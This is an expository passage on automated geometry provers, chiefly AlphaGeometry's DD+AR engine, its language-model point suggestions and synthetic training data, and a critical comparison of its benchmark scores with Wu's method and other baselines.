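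Full-angles were also the basis of a separate prover, the full-angle method. Chou, Gao and Zhang (1996), in *Automated generation of readable proofs with geometric invariants*, reported short proofs of more than a hundred difficult theorems. The method uses 14 basic rules and 7 combinations of them. It first derives facts from the hypotheses, as a DD does. If the conclusion is not among them, the method works backwards from it, eliminating points and lines from the full-angles until it reaches facts it has already derived. One of its proofs, of Miquel's theorem about the circles around a five-pointed star, has 12 main steps, or 46 steps when written out in full. Two of the main steps use a simpler, four-line version of the theorem, which the program had already derived in the forward stage.

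### One method, several lists of rules

According to Trinh and colleagues, Chou, Gao and Zhang supplied 75 rules for their DD. The choice of rules determines what a DD can prove, and programs called DD use different lists. Baeta and Quaresma had to correct the published list before they could implement it. One rule applied the predicate for three points on a line to four points, and another used a segment equality that the article had not defined.

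They also found that JGEX, the only program they knew of that used the method, has a different list of rules. The rule about FG and DE quoted above is missing from the article, and without it the published rules cannot prove the first example supplied with JGEX's own DD. A score for "the deductive database" therefore depends on the particular list of rules as well as the method.

Programs also differ in how they handle side conditions. Wu's method produces its non-degeneracy conditions as polynomials, whereas synthetic provers often check such conditions on a numerical drawing. *GeoLogic* (Olšák, 2020), which describes an interactive geometry prover, defends this practice. The prover reads facts such as the orientation of a triangle from the drawing, and accepts them only if they hold by a clear margin. The resulting proof covers the case in the drawing and others close to it. To prove the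 general theorem, one must still show that the remaining cases work the same way or cannot occur.

### Algebraic reasoning

Much of an olympiad solution is angle chasing, which means adding and subtracting angles until two turn out to be equal. A list of rules handles this poorly because each pattern of addition needs its own rule. The original DD had a few such rules, which Trinh and colleagues judged too limited. They added algebraic reasoning (AR), which replaces these rules with linear algebra.

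AR first chooses variables that turn each kind of equality into a statement about differences:

| Kind of equality | Variables | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| ∠ABC = ∠XYZ | s(AB), the direction of line AB measured from the horizontal axis | s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ) |
| AB : CD = EF : GH | the logarithm of each length | log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH |
| AB = CD, with A and B on line l and C and D on line m | the position of each point along its line | (A, l) − (B, l) = (C, m) − (D, m) |

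Taking logarithms turns the division in a ratio into a subtraction. All three equations now have the form a − b = c − d, or a − b − c + d = 0. AR writes each one as a row of a matrix with one column per variable. The row has the entries +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the columns for a, b, c and d, and zeros elsewhere. Two more columns, for π and for 1, let the equations include constants such as a right angle or the ratio 1:2.

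Trinh and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three equalities: a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. One variable occurs twice in each equality, so its entries add up to 2 or −2.

| Equality | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b = b − c | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d − c = a − d | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − c = c − e | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, adds multiples of rows to one another until each row gives one variable in terms of the free variables. Adding the first two rows here gives −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d. Substituting d for b in the third row gives c = 0.5d + 0.5e, and the first row then gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e.

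If the letters are positions of points on a line, the first equality puts b halfway between a and c, and the second puts d there too, so b and d are the same point. The third equality isn't needed. After each deduction, AlphaGeometry runs a second calculation to find a smallest set of input equations that is enough for the result, so that unnecessary facts don't end up in the proof.

The division by 2 at the end needs more care for directions of lines. Two crossing lines have two bisectors, at right angles to each other, and both satisfy the equation for a bisector. So 2b = 2d implies only that the lines b and d are parallel or perpendicular. Todd's method also solves linear equations between directions, and it has a similar ambiguity about whole turns, which it resolves using a numerical sketch of the figure.

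After the elimination, AR tests every choice of two, three or four variables for a new equality of the form x₁ = x₂, x₁ − x₂ = x₂ − x₃ or x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄. It passes the equalities it finds to DD.

Linear equations cover only part of the algebra in school geometry. The Pythagorean theorem adds squares of lengths, which is not linear in the lengths or their logarithms, and Sicca and colleagues list it among the things AlphaGeometry could not use. They also found that AlphaGeometry had no predicate for the size of an angle, so nobody could ask it for the third angle of a triangle given the other two, even though AR could easily have calculated it.

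### The two engines in alternation

DD+AR runs the two engines in turn. If DD derives that AB is parallel to CD, AR receives a new row with 1 in the column for AB's direction and −1 in the column for CD's. The equalities AR then derives may let DD apply a rule it could not apply before. This continues until neither engine finds anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

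Simson's theorem, which the previous section treated with polynomials, shows the division of labour. Let X be a point on the circumcircle of ABC, and let P, Q and R be the feet of the perpendiculars from X to BC, CA and AB. DD begins with the right angles. The angles CPX and CQX are both right angles, so C, X, P and Q lie on one circle, and for the same reason so do B, X, P and R. The rule for four points on a circle, together with the perpendiculars, gives AR four equations:

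- s(PQ) − s(BC) = s(XQ) − s(XC), from the circle through C, X, P and Q
- s(PR) − s(BC) = s(XR) − s(XB), from the circle through B, X, P and R
- s(AB) − s(XB) = s(CA) − s(XC), from the circumcircle
- s(XQ) − s(CA) = s(XR) − s(AB), because both sides are a right angle

Subtracting the second equation from the first and simplifying with the other two gives s(PQ) = s(PR). AR passes DD the fact that PQ and PR are parallel. Since they share the point P, DD derives that P, Q and R lie on one line.

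Olšák proves the same theorem in GeoLogic with almost the same steps. A person chooses the circles and asks for the angle equalities that follow from them. GeoLogic then completes the angle chase and automatically derives that the three feet lie on one line.

### When the proof needs another point

Neither DD nor AR can add a new point. DD's rules draw conclusions only about points that already occur in their conditions, and AR derives relations only between variables it already has. If a proof needs an auxiliary point, DD+AR stops at its fixpoint until AlphaGeometry's language model supplies one.

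Chou, Gao and Zhang had already dealt with this by using 18 hand-written heuristics to suggest auxiliary points. One applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. It extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. O is then the midpoint of AC and equally far from A, B and C, so rules about midpoints and circles can be applied. When the DD reached its fixpoint, it could add such points and resume. To keep their number finite, the program never built a new point from one it had added earlier. This also ruled out any proof in which the second auxiliary point depends on the first.

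Each added point also enlarges the search. Adding an eleventh point raises the number of ways to write an equality between two angles from four million to about nine million.

Whether a proof needs an auxiliary point depends on the rules as well as on the theorem. For the triangle with AB = AC, a prover that has only congruent triangles needs the midpoint of BC. Ye and colleagues include the equality of the two base angles among their basic rules for full-angles, and a prover with that rule finishes in one step. Something similar can happen with olympiad problems. Sicca and colleagues report that their revised engine, without a language model, proved one of the five items on which AlphaGeometry had failed, half of the six-point problem from 2008. The share of problems that need a neural network to suggest points therefore depends partly on how good the engine is.

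### What existed before 2024

The parts of DD+AR appeared over almost three decades:

| Published | Method | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Full-angle method | Mainly angles and circles, with automatic search |
| 2000 | Deductive database with heuristics | General rules and automatic search, but little algebra |
| 2020 | GeoLogic | Linear algebra for angles and ratios, with a person choosing the rules |
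| 2022 | Todd's angle method | Linear algebra for angles only |
| January 2024 | DD+AR | General rules and linear algebra for angles, ratios and distances, with automatic search |

Trinh and colleagues credit GeoLogic and Todd as forerunners, and say that they extended GeoLogic's elimination procedure to distances and constants. They claim that combining it with DD is new. This is their assessment of their own work, but it is consistent with the earlier programs. JGEX searched automatically but had only a few rules for algebra. Olšák's GeoLogic had the algebra and drew on both DD and the full-angle method, but it was a tool for people to find proofs with. Sicca and colleagues, who work outside Google DeepMind, call AlphaGeometry's engine an extension and reimplementation of the one from 2000.

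Trinh and colleagues report that DD solved 7 of the thirty olympiad problems and DD+AR solved 14. Both engines are purely symbolic, but calling both scores "classical" would be misleading because only DD was available before AlphaGeometry.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing AlphaGeometry with DD+AR shows what the language model contributed, because the two share an engine and differ in how they choose auxiliary points. A baseline for what machines could do in 2023 has to exclude AR and any combination that includes it. Gaussian elimination is far older than computers, and someone could probably have combined it with a deductive database soon after 2000, but there is no record of such a program to test.

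## AlphaGeometry's 2024 result and the baselines it chose

AlphaGeometry is DD+AR with a language model that proposes an auxiliary point whenever the engine gets stuck. Its score of 25 therefore comes from both a better engine and a better way of choosing points. The baselines in the 2024 paper show roughly how much each contributed.

### A short proof from start to finish

Trinh and colleagues' published code includes a small example, the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. If D is the point where the altitudes from B and C cross, then BD is perpendicular to AC and CD is perpendicular to AB, and the goal is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC. DD+AR fails to prove this, running out of new facts in less than a fiftieth of a second.

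The language model then receives the problem as a line of text and returns two suggestions, each with a score. One is a point whose distances from C and B equal AB and AC. The other is E, the point where AC and BD cross, which is the foot of the altitude from B. E has the slightly higher score (−1.10 against −1.19), so the program tries it first, and the engine finds a proof in nine steps. In condensed form, it goes like this:

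1. Triangles BEA and CED both have a right angle at E. The angle at A in the first equals the angle at D in the second, because AB ⟂ CD and AC ⟂ BD. The triangles are therefore similar, and EB : EC = EA : ED.
2. Triangles BEC and AED also have right angles at E, and by the same ratio they are similar too. So ∠EBC = ∠EAD.
3. BE is perpendicular to AE, and BC makes the same angle with BE as AD makes with AE. Therefore AD is perpendicular to BC.

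None of these steps is possible until E is added to the figure. The program solves olympiad problems the same way, but the first suggestion often fails, and the program may have to add several points.

### Training on random figures

To learn which points help, the model needed many examples of proofs that use auxiliary points. Very few human proofs are machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues used DD+AR to generate the examples.

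The program draws a random figure by choosing constructions from a list, such as "take the midpoint" or "take the excentre". DD+AR derives everything it can about the figure and records which earlier facts each new one came from. The program then picks any derived fact and follows these records back to the hypotheses that fact depends on. This step, called traceback, yields a theorem and its proof.

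Sometimes the proof uses points that the theorem's statement doesn't need. In the paper's illustration, the derived fact is again that line HA is perpendicular to BC, but the proof uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to construct H, A, B or C. Traceback identifies D and E as extra, and the program moves them from the statement to the start of the proof, as auxiliary points. The engine can't add points itself, but it could use D and E because they were already in the random figure.

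A proof might also use auxiliary points it doesn't need. To find them, the program deletes each subset of the auxiliary points, runs DD+AR again, and keeps the smallest proof that still works.

The team generated nearly a billion random figures on 100,000 CPU workers over 72 hours. This produced about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million remained after duplicates were removed, and 9 million of those contain at least one auxiliary point. Only about 0.05% of the proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the olympiad problems, though the longest has 247 steps.

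Trinh and colleagues searched the data for the thirty test problems and found none. Kahn (2024) wrongly reported in *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* that the team had started from olympiad questions and generated similar ones, which would have made the test much less convincing. Olympiad problems could still have influenced the data indirectly, because the people who wrote the list of constructions knew what such problems look like.

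The language model is a transformer with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Each training example is a string of text that gives the hypotheses, then the conclusion, then the proof. Pretraining used all 100 million proofs, and fine-tuning used the 9 million with auxiliary points. Since those points come straight after the conclusion, the trained model will continue the statement of a new problem by suggesting a point.

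### Search and machine time

AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising options at once. In each round, the model generates 32 constructions for every figure under consideration, and the engine searches for a proof in the extended figures. If it finds none, the program carries the 512 highest-scoring figures into the next round, so a round can involve up to 16,384 constructions. The search stops after 16 rounds.

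The methods in the comparison had very different resources:

| Method | Machines | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method and Gröbner bases | One existing implementation, without parallel search | 48 hours |
| DD+AR with hand-written heuristics | 250 parallel workers per problem | 1.5 hours |
| AlphaGeometry | Four GPU workers per problem, and 10,000 processor workers shared by all thirty problems | 16 rounds of search |

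The 250 workers were meant to match AlphaGeometry. Trinh and colleagues timed the engine on each problem and calculated that AlphaGeometry would need four GPUs and 250 processor workers to finish within the olympiad's time limits. Google DeepMind relied on this calculation when it announced that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 problems in competition time. In the actual run, workers that finished a problem early moved to the others, so a hard problem could use far more than 250.

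This is a reasonably fair comparison of how well the two methods choose points with similar computing power, but it leaves out the computation used for training. Generating the training data took 7.2 million processor-hours, enough to run the heuristic baseline on 19,200 problems. However, this only had to be done once, and the trained model can work on any number of new problems.

Trinh and colleagues gave the heuristic baseline many parallel attempts, but gave Wu's method more time for a single attempt. They did not run the algebraic methods on parallel machines because these methods follow a fixed sequence of steps, which extra processors don't change. That is true of a single run, but the size of the polynomials depends on the choice of coordinates, and 250 workers could have tried 250 different choices.

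### The full score table

Trinh and colleagues tested ten methods and two reduced versions of AlphaGeometry on the thirty problems. The last two columns show which methods use a neural network and which already existed.

| Method | Problems solved | Neural network | Existed before AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröbner bases | 4 | No | Yes |
| Wu's method | 10 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 | Yes | Yes |
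| Full-angle method | 2 | No | Yes |
| DD | 7 | No | Yes |
| DD with heuristics | 9 | No | Yes |
| DD+AR | 14 | No | No |
| DD+AR with points from GPT-4 | 15 | Yes | No |
| DD+AR with heuristics | 18 | No | No |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 | Yes | No |

Trinh and colleagues divide the gain into two parts. Adding AR to DD raised the score from 7 to 14, and adding the language model raised it by another 11, to 25. By this count, the language model contributed more. But an engine that cannot add points to the diagram is a weak baseline for a system whose main purpose is to add them. DD with heuristics, which can add points, scores 9. Adding AR raises that to 18, and replacing the heuristics with the language model raises it to 25. AR then accounts for nine of the sixteen extra problems and the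 language model for seven.

Even this division is approximate. The paper mentions the 250 workers only for the baseline that scored 18, so part of the rise from 9 to 18 may come from extra computation. DD+AR also generated the language model's training data, so some of the model's skill comes from that engine.

Hand-written rules could probably also do better than these heuristics. Chou, Gao and Zhang wrote them for DD, long before anyone combined it with AR. Trinh and colleagues point out that a good strategy for adding points must depend on the engine that will use them. As evidence, they cite the version without pretraining, which was trained only on proofs with auxiliary points and so had far fewer examples of what the engine can deduce without help. It solved four fewer problems than the full system. The old heuristics have a similar handicap, because they don't take AR into account.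 The score of 18 therefore comes from using one old list of rules with the new engine, and a list written for that engine might do better.

The table also has no row for points chosen at random, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the model's choice of points and how much from trying thousands of points with a fast engine. Duan and colleagues later tested random points.

The rows with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, show that the choice of neural network matters. On its own, GPT-4 solved none of the problems, although solutions to IMO problems were public and could have been in its training data. When it suggested auxiliary points to the engine, the number of problems solved rose from 14 to 15. With the much smaller model trained on geometry, it rose to 25.

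Trinh and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry with less data and less search:

| Change | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the training data | 21 |
| 8 figures carried forward per round instead of 512 | 21 |
| 2 rounds of search instead of 16 | 21 |

With any one of these cuts, AlphaGeometry still beat the heuristics, but by only three problems. Long chains of auxiliary constructions were rarely necessary. Of the 25 problems it solved, 14 needed no constructions, two rounds of suggestions were enough for seven more, and four needed a deeper search.

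### The 231 easier problems

Thirty problems make a small test, so the team also tested on 231 problems from the collection that comes with JGEX. These include textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and well-known theorems. Most are easier than IMO problems, but a few, such as Morley's theorem, are harder.

| Method | Share solved | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | 75% | about 173 |
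| DD+AR | 85.7% | 198 |
| DD+AR with heuristics | 92.2% | 213 |
| AlphaGeometry | 98.7% | 228 |

The methods rank in the same order as on the olympiad problems, but the engine alone solves six out of seven problems here. The language model leads the heuristics by 15 problems, or 6.5 percentage points, compared with 23 points on IMO-AG-30. An easier test leaves less room for a difference, although AlphaGeometry solved 15 of the 18 problems that the heuristics failed to solve.

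Trinh and colleagues found nearly 20 of the JGEX problems among the synthetic theorems used for training, which is more than the lead of 15. The model may have seen the right auxiliary points for some of them during training. The overlap matters only for problems that the engine can't solve alone, and there may be few of those among the 20. Still, the lead on this set is weaker evidence than the lead on the thirty olympiad problems, where they found no overlap.

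The result for Wu's method is surprisingly low, given how many classical theorems Chou's program had proved with it in the 1980s. Chou's book listed only successes, but 58 failures on mostly easy problems could still suggest that the particular program, or the way the team used it, caused some of the failures.

### Why the paper compares 25 with 10

The abstract of the 2024 paper compares AlphaGeometry's 25 solved problems with "the previous best method that only solves ten problems". In the results section, Trinh and colleagues report a baseline that solved 18 and call it the strongest. Someone who read only the abstract would not know about this baseline. They also would not know that the engine was new, because the abstract mentions only that a language model guides "a symbolic deduction engine". They would naturally conclude that the neural network accounted for the fifteen additional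 problems.

There is a good case for using the 10 as the baseline, because it is the highest score in the table for any method that existed before AlphaGeometry. The 18 depends on an engine the same team had just built, so treating it as the earlier state of the art would count part of the team's own work against them.

Wu's method was decades old, but Trinh and colleagues produced its score on these problems themselves, by assembling the test set and running the old provers on it. In the online discussion thread *AlphaGeometry*, which Van Doorn (2024) started on the day the paper appeared, the mathematician Heather Macbeth counted this work as part of the contribution. She noted that the older provers, which solved 4 to 10 problems, were already ahead of earlier AI results on IMO problems.

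The low score for Wu's method therefore depended on how well one team had run someone else's software. Julien Narboux, an expert on geometry provers, asked in the same thread which implementation the team had used, because programs for polynomial algebra had improved greatly over the years. The paper identifies the implementation only by a reference to JGEX, which dates from around 2010. Sinha and colleagues later raised the score to 15.

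Trinh and colleagues also argue that algebraic methods are the wrong kind of competitor. They say AI researchers are interested in general, human-like search, and Wu's method is neither. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* similarly argues for synthetic methods because they are better suited to carrying over what researchers learn to other fields. Without Wu's method, the best earlier score is 9, from DD with heuristics, and AlphaGeometry's lead grows by one, so the team did not pick Wu's method to make the gap look larger.

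Readability can't justify leaving out the 18, though. Both systems use the same engine to produce proofs and differ only in where the auxiliary points come from, so the proofs found with heuristics are just as readable as AlphaGeometry's.

The proofs also have gaps, although Evan Chen, the coach who assessed some of them for Google DeepMind, praised them as "verifiable and clean". Joseph Myers, who had formalised an IMO geometry problem in Lean, noted in the thread that they lack the steps needed to rule out degenerate cases. Such steps had taken up most of the work in his own formal proof. Narboux cited AlphaGeometry's rule that if E is the midpoint of AB and F the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. The rule does not require B and C to be different points. Olšák added that AlphaGeometry, like his own GeoLogic, relies on a numerical drawing for the arrangement of points, so nobody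 can translate its proofs directly into formal mathematics. Human markers often accept such gaps, because contestants leave out obvious conditions too.

### The first program above the average contestant

In their conclusion, Trinh and colleagues claim that AlphaGeometry is the first computer program to outperform the average IMO contestant at proving theorems in plane geometry. But the paper also reports that DD+AR with heuristics, which uses no neural network, solved 18 problems, more than the contestants' average of 15.2.

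The two results appeared in the same paper, so the heuristic baseline did not pass the average contestant any earlier. If the claim means only that no program had done this before the paper, the table supports it, since the best older method is five problems short. But the claim credits the wrong system with being first, because on these figures the new engine needed only some way of adding points to pass the average contestant. The language model then raised the score almost to the level of a gold medallist.

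How secure is a lead of 2.8 problems? Macbeth went through the translations and found four cases where AlphaGeometry got credit for less than the contest had asked:

- In problem 4 of 2003 and problem 5 of 2004, contestants had to prove an "if and only if" statement, and the translation kept only one direction.
- Problem 5 of 2005 asks contestants to show that a certain point exists, and the translation tells the program which point it is.
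- AlphaGeometry proved only one of the two halves of problem 1 of 2008, which the test counts as a full problem.

She also listed five problems that the test had left out, though the language could plausibly have expressed them. She estimated the result at "more like 21/32", or 66% instead of 83%, but still found it impressive.

These shortcuts helped every prover, so they have little effect on comparisons between programs, but they matter more for the comparison with people. If all four problems were among the 18 that the heuristic baseline solved, not counting them would reduce its score to 14, below the average contestant. AlphaGeometry would still have 21. This correction is harsh because a marker would give some credit for half a proof, although partial credit also raises the human average. AlphaGeometry is above the average contestant under any reasonable way of counting. The heuristic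 baseline probably is too, but the evidence is weaker.

### How Google DeepMind and the press reported it

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* by Trinh and Luong (2024), gives scores of 25 for AlphaGeometry, 10 for "the previous state-of-the-art system" and 25.9 for the average gold medallist. It mentions neither the 18 nor the 14 that the engine solved alone. It explains that the system combines a language model with a rule-based engine, but calls such engines potentially "slow" and inflexible on hard problems. According to the instructions published with the code, the engine proves the first problem of the 2000 olympiad without help. This takes less than a minute, according to the log.

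Most press reports repeated the same comparison. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reported that Wu's algorithm "managed to solve only 10". MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's New AI System Can Solve Complex Geometry Problems*, said the older system "completed only 10" and dated it to 1978. The program that scored 10 was about thirty years newer than the method, so the 1978 date makes it look as if AlphaGeometry had beaten the best that a computer could do in the 1970s.

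Other reports gave no earlier score. Kahn called AlphaGeometry "a significant advance over previous AI systems" without saying what those systems could do. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explained the method well, but said that listing every possible deduction "isn't feasible" for an IMO problem. DD+AR does this and solves almost half of the thirty problems. A commenter pointed out that algebraic software solves about 10, but wrongly added that the deductive part of AlphaGeometry solves 21 without deep learning. The version that solves 21 uses a language model that had no pretraining.

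The result also surprised experts outside the team. Van Doorn, a mathematics professor at Bonn, told MIT Technology Review that he had expected it to be "multiple years away". The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI at the Olympiad* reports that Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, called the results "stunning and breathtaking".

The day after publication, Trinh wrote in van Doorn's thread that the press had focused on the chart ranking AlphaGeometry against human medallists instead of on the table of machine scores. He called this unfortunate and "our own doing". He explained that the chart was only meant to give an intuitive sense of where the system stood relative to people, whereas in the table every program had worked on the same translated problems and either solved them or failed.

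## The April 2024 re-run of Wu's method

Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method on the thirty problems again. They solved 15 with it, while Trinh and colleagues had solved 10. They also ran DD+AR from AlphaGeometry's published code and confirmed its score of 14. They took all the other scores from the AlphaGeometry paper.

### From contest problem to proof

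The team translated the problems by hand into JGEX figures. JGEX then turns each figure into polynomials and does the divisions. For several problems, the researchers checked that the equations correctly expressed the hypotheses and conclusion. They do not report checking whether the contest problems guarantee the side conditions that Wu's method produced, so some proofs might leave special cases open.

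JGEX lacks the constructions needed to enter four of the thirty problems. The score of 15 out of 30 counts these as failures, but Wu's method solved 58% of the 26 problems it was given. Bethgelab's *simplegeometry*, the online repository of Bethge's research group, contains 27 translated problems rather than 26. The missing ones are 2008 P6 (the sixth problem of 2008), 2019 P2 and 2022 P4.

The re-run used a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method proved 14 problems within five seconds each and one more, 2015 P4, in three minutes. On the others it ran out of memory before the five minutes were up, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

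Some of the failed problems might be solvable on the same laptop with a higher memory limit. According to Bethgelab's *SimpleGeometry*, the guide to the repository, the team left JGEX's memory limit at its default, which users can raise, for example to 10 GB. JGEX is a Java program, and Java by default usually lets a program use about a quarter of the machine's memory, which would be 4 GB here. The team reports no run with a higher limit, so 15 is best read as the minimum number of problems this software can solve.

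Sinha and colleagues then combined Wu's method with other provers, running two side by side and stopping as soon as either found a proof. Neither prover could use anything the other had derived. Wu's method and DD+AR together solved 21 problems, and Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

### Two problems that AlphaGeometry could not solve

Wu's method proved two of the five problems on which AlphaGeometry had failed. One is 2008 P1B, the second half of the six-point problem from the first section. The first half is to prove that the four points on two sides of the triangle lie on a circle, and the second half adds a point from the third side.

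A short calculation by hand shows why algebra suits this problem. Put the centre O of the triangle's circumcircle at the origin and treat the corners A, B and C as vectors, each of length R. The orthocentre is then H = A + B + C, and the midpoint of BC is M = (B + C)/2. Since OM is perpendicular to BC and A₁ lies on BC, the Pythagorean theorem gives

OA₁² = OM² + MA₁² = OM² + MH²

The second step holds because the circle around M passes through both A₁ and H. Multiplying out gives

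OA₁² = 2R² + A·B + B·C + C·A

where the dots stand for scalar products. The right-hand side doesn't change if A, B and C swap places, so the other five points are at the same distance from O, and all six lie on one circle. AlphaGeometry could not have found this argument, because its algebra is linear and it has no Pythagorean theorem. Wu's method works with squares from the start.

The other problem, 2021 P3, is much harder for people. The third problem of each day is usually the hardest, and this one has a complicated figure:

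- D is a point inside an acute triangle ABC, with AB longer than AC, and AD bisects the angle at A.
- E lies on AC with ∠ADE = ∠BCD, and F lies on AB with ∠FDA = ∠DBC.
- X lies on the line AC with CX = BX.
- O₁ and O₂ are the centres of the circles through A, D, C and through E, X, D.

The task is to prove that the lines BC, EF and O₁O₂ meet at one point. Wu's method did this in at most five seconds. Most of the conditions are equalities between angles or lengths, which translate directly into equations. The method can't express the conditions that D lies inside the triangle and that AB is longer than AC, so its proof cannot depend on either.

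In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues wrote that no other automatic prover had solved these two problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* later reported a system that solves all thirty. Newclid, the rewritten engine, also proved 2008 P1B, but according to its *JGEX problems datasets*, people reformulated the problem to cover both halves and suggested the auxiliary points.

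### Which problems each method solves

In the published scores, Wu's method solves 15 problems, DD+AR solves 14 and the two together solve 21, so they have 8 in common. The same calculation gives an overlap of 13 between Wu's method and AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry runs DD+AR before it adds any points, so the 25 problems it solves include the 14 that DD+AR solves.

| Problems in IMO-AG-30 | Number | Wu's method solves | Wu's method does not solve |
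|---|---|---|---|
| DD+AR solves alone | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry solves by adding points | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry does not solve | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 15 | 15 |

For a synthetic prover, the problems get harder from the first row to the third. Wu's method solves 57%, 45% and 40% of the problems in the three rows, but each row has so few problems that these differences could easily be chance. DD+AR fails when a necessary auxiliary point is missing, while Wu's method can do without the point because the equations for a figure already determine everything about it. Wu's method fails when the polynomials get too large, and their size has little to do with how many extra points a human proof would need.

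Wu's method also solves five of the eleven problems that AlphaGeometry's language model added to the engine's score. AlphaGeometry solves six problems that the symbolic pair does not, and the pair solves two that AlphaGeometry does not, so AlphaGeometry leads by a net four problems, 25 to 21.

Judging by the problem list in *imo_ag_30*, the three problems that neither Wu's method nor AlphaGeometry solved are 2008 P6, 2011 P6 and 2019 P2. The repository has no translation of 2008 P6 or 2019 P2, so Wu's method seems to have been tried on only three of AlphaGeometry's five failures. It solved two of those three.

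*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), which introduced the prover TongGeometry, repeats the common objections that Wu's method needs too much time and memory and is of limited interest to human readers. The re-run supports the objection about memory but not the one about time. Sinha and colleagues accept that the proofs are hard to read, but argue that this alone is no reason to dismiss the method. They consider human-like reasoning and general capability separate qualities, each worth having.

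### Why 15 and not 10?

Neither paper explains the difference in scores. Trinh and colleagues published first, when there was no second score to compare, and Sinha and colleagues report the higher score without saying what they did differently.

The earlier team allowed 48 hours per problem and the later one five minutes, so computing time does not explain the gap. Memory could, because a longer time limit does not help a program that runs out of memory in the first few minutes. For that to be the cause, the earlier team must have had less memory than a laptop with default settings. This seems unlikely, but it is possible if many copies of the program shared one machine.

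The software was probably much the same, since both papers refer to JGEX. Sinha and colleagues also cite the work to revive JGEX, described in *Open Source Prover in the Attic* (2024). The improvements discussed there include a clearer display of the deductive database's proofs, which would not affect Wu's method. A bug fix elsewhere in the program could have affected the results, but there is no direct evidence of one.

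That leaves translation as the most likely cause, since the way someone draws a figure affects the size of the polynomials. A person translating thirty problems one at a time can notice a problem with a figure and redraw it. Trinh and colleagues had 261 problems to translate, counting the easier set, which may have made this kind of checking harder.

According to the repository's guide, the two halves of 2002 P2, for example, require the user to start a separate copy of JGEX, redraw the figure from scratch and run the prover there. Anyone who ran the translated files in bulk would have recorded two failures. If both halves are among the 15, as the instruction suggests, the need to redraw the figure could account for two of the five extra problems.

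Poor documentation can have a similar effect. In *Position*, Genevaux and Frieder use Newclid's implementation of the JGEX problem language as a case study. They argue that missing examples and differences between the manual and the program can limit what researchers manage to express, without their noticing, and so bias a benchmark. This may explain some of the four problems that Sinha and colleagues could not translate.

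The Gröbner basis score of 4 may also be too low. *Open Source Prover in the Attic* notes that JGEX's version of this method is often slower than its other provers, and that other programs have since become much faster. One of them, Giac, is built into GeoGebra. Sinha and colleagues did not rerun the Gröbner basis method.

### How classical is the score of 21?

Sinha and colleagues present 21 as the result of a "classic method" that rivals a silver medallist. But 21 is almost exactly halfway between the bronze and silver averages, so "better than bronze" would describe it just as well.

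Calling the methods "classic" is a bigger problem, because only DD+AR solved six of the 21 problems, and AR was three months old. The paper's introduction credits AlphaGeometry with adding AR to DD, but the abstract lists "angle, ratio, and distance chasing" among the classic synthetic methods. The total of 21 is a fair measure of what provers can do without a neural network, but not of what they could do before 2024.

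Sinha and colleagues also claim that, to their knowledge, theirs is the only symbolic baseline above the average contestant. This is wrong, because DD+AR with hand-written heuristics had already scored 18 in AlphaGeometry's own table. They say that their combination beats all traditional methods by six problems, but six is its lead over Wu's method alone, and its lead over the heuristic baseline is three. The claim was still in *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* when Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop later in 2024.

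Both versions also contain a smaller error. They compare the symbolic pair's score of 21 with that of a reduced AlphaGeometry "without fine-tuning", but the reduced system that scored 21 had fine-tuning and lacked pretraining. The system without fine-tuning scored 23, two more than the symbolic pair.

The claim that the result required few resources is better supported. The pair needs no training data or graphics processor, and it ran on one laptop with five minutes per problem. The reduced version of AlphaGeometry that it matches was trained on 9 million proofs.

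### What older software could have solved

Combining Wu's method with the deductive database from 2000, without AR, would give an estimate of what machines could do before AlphaGeometry. Sinha and colleagues do not report this combination, although JGEX contains both provers and their files work with either. The published scores do set limits on how well the combination could perform.

Wu's method combined with DD solves at least 15 problems, because Wu's method alone solves 15. The combination can't solve more than 21, because DD+AR should solve everything that DD solves, and Wu's method already solves 8 of DD+AR's 14 problems, leaving only 6 to add. In Trinh and colleagues' test, DD solved 7 of those 14. The combination reaches 21 if these 7 include all 6 that Wu's method misses, and stays at 15 if Wu's method solves all 7.

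Both extremes are somewhat unlikely. If DD's seven were a random half of the fourteen, about three of them would be new, and the total would be 18. Only 8 of the 3,432 ways to choose seven problems from fourteen would add nothing. The true chance of adding nothing is higher, because problems with few objects may suit both methods. Still, a single problem that DD solves and Wu's method does not would bring the combined total to 16, above the average contestant's score.

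The old DD could also add points by heuristics, and it solved 9 problems that way. The two extra problems might both be new, so Wu's method and this version could together solve at most 23.

| Methods available before 2024 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues ran it | 10 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 15 |
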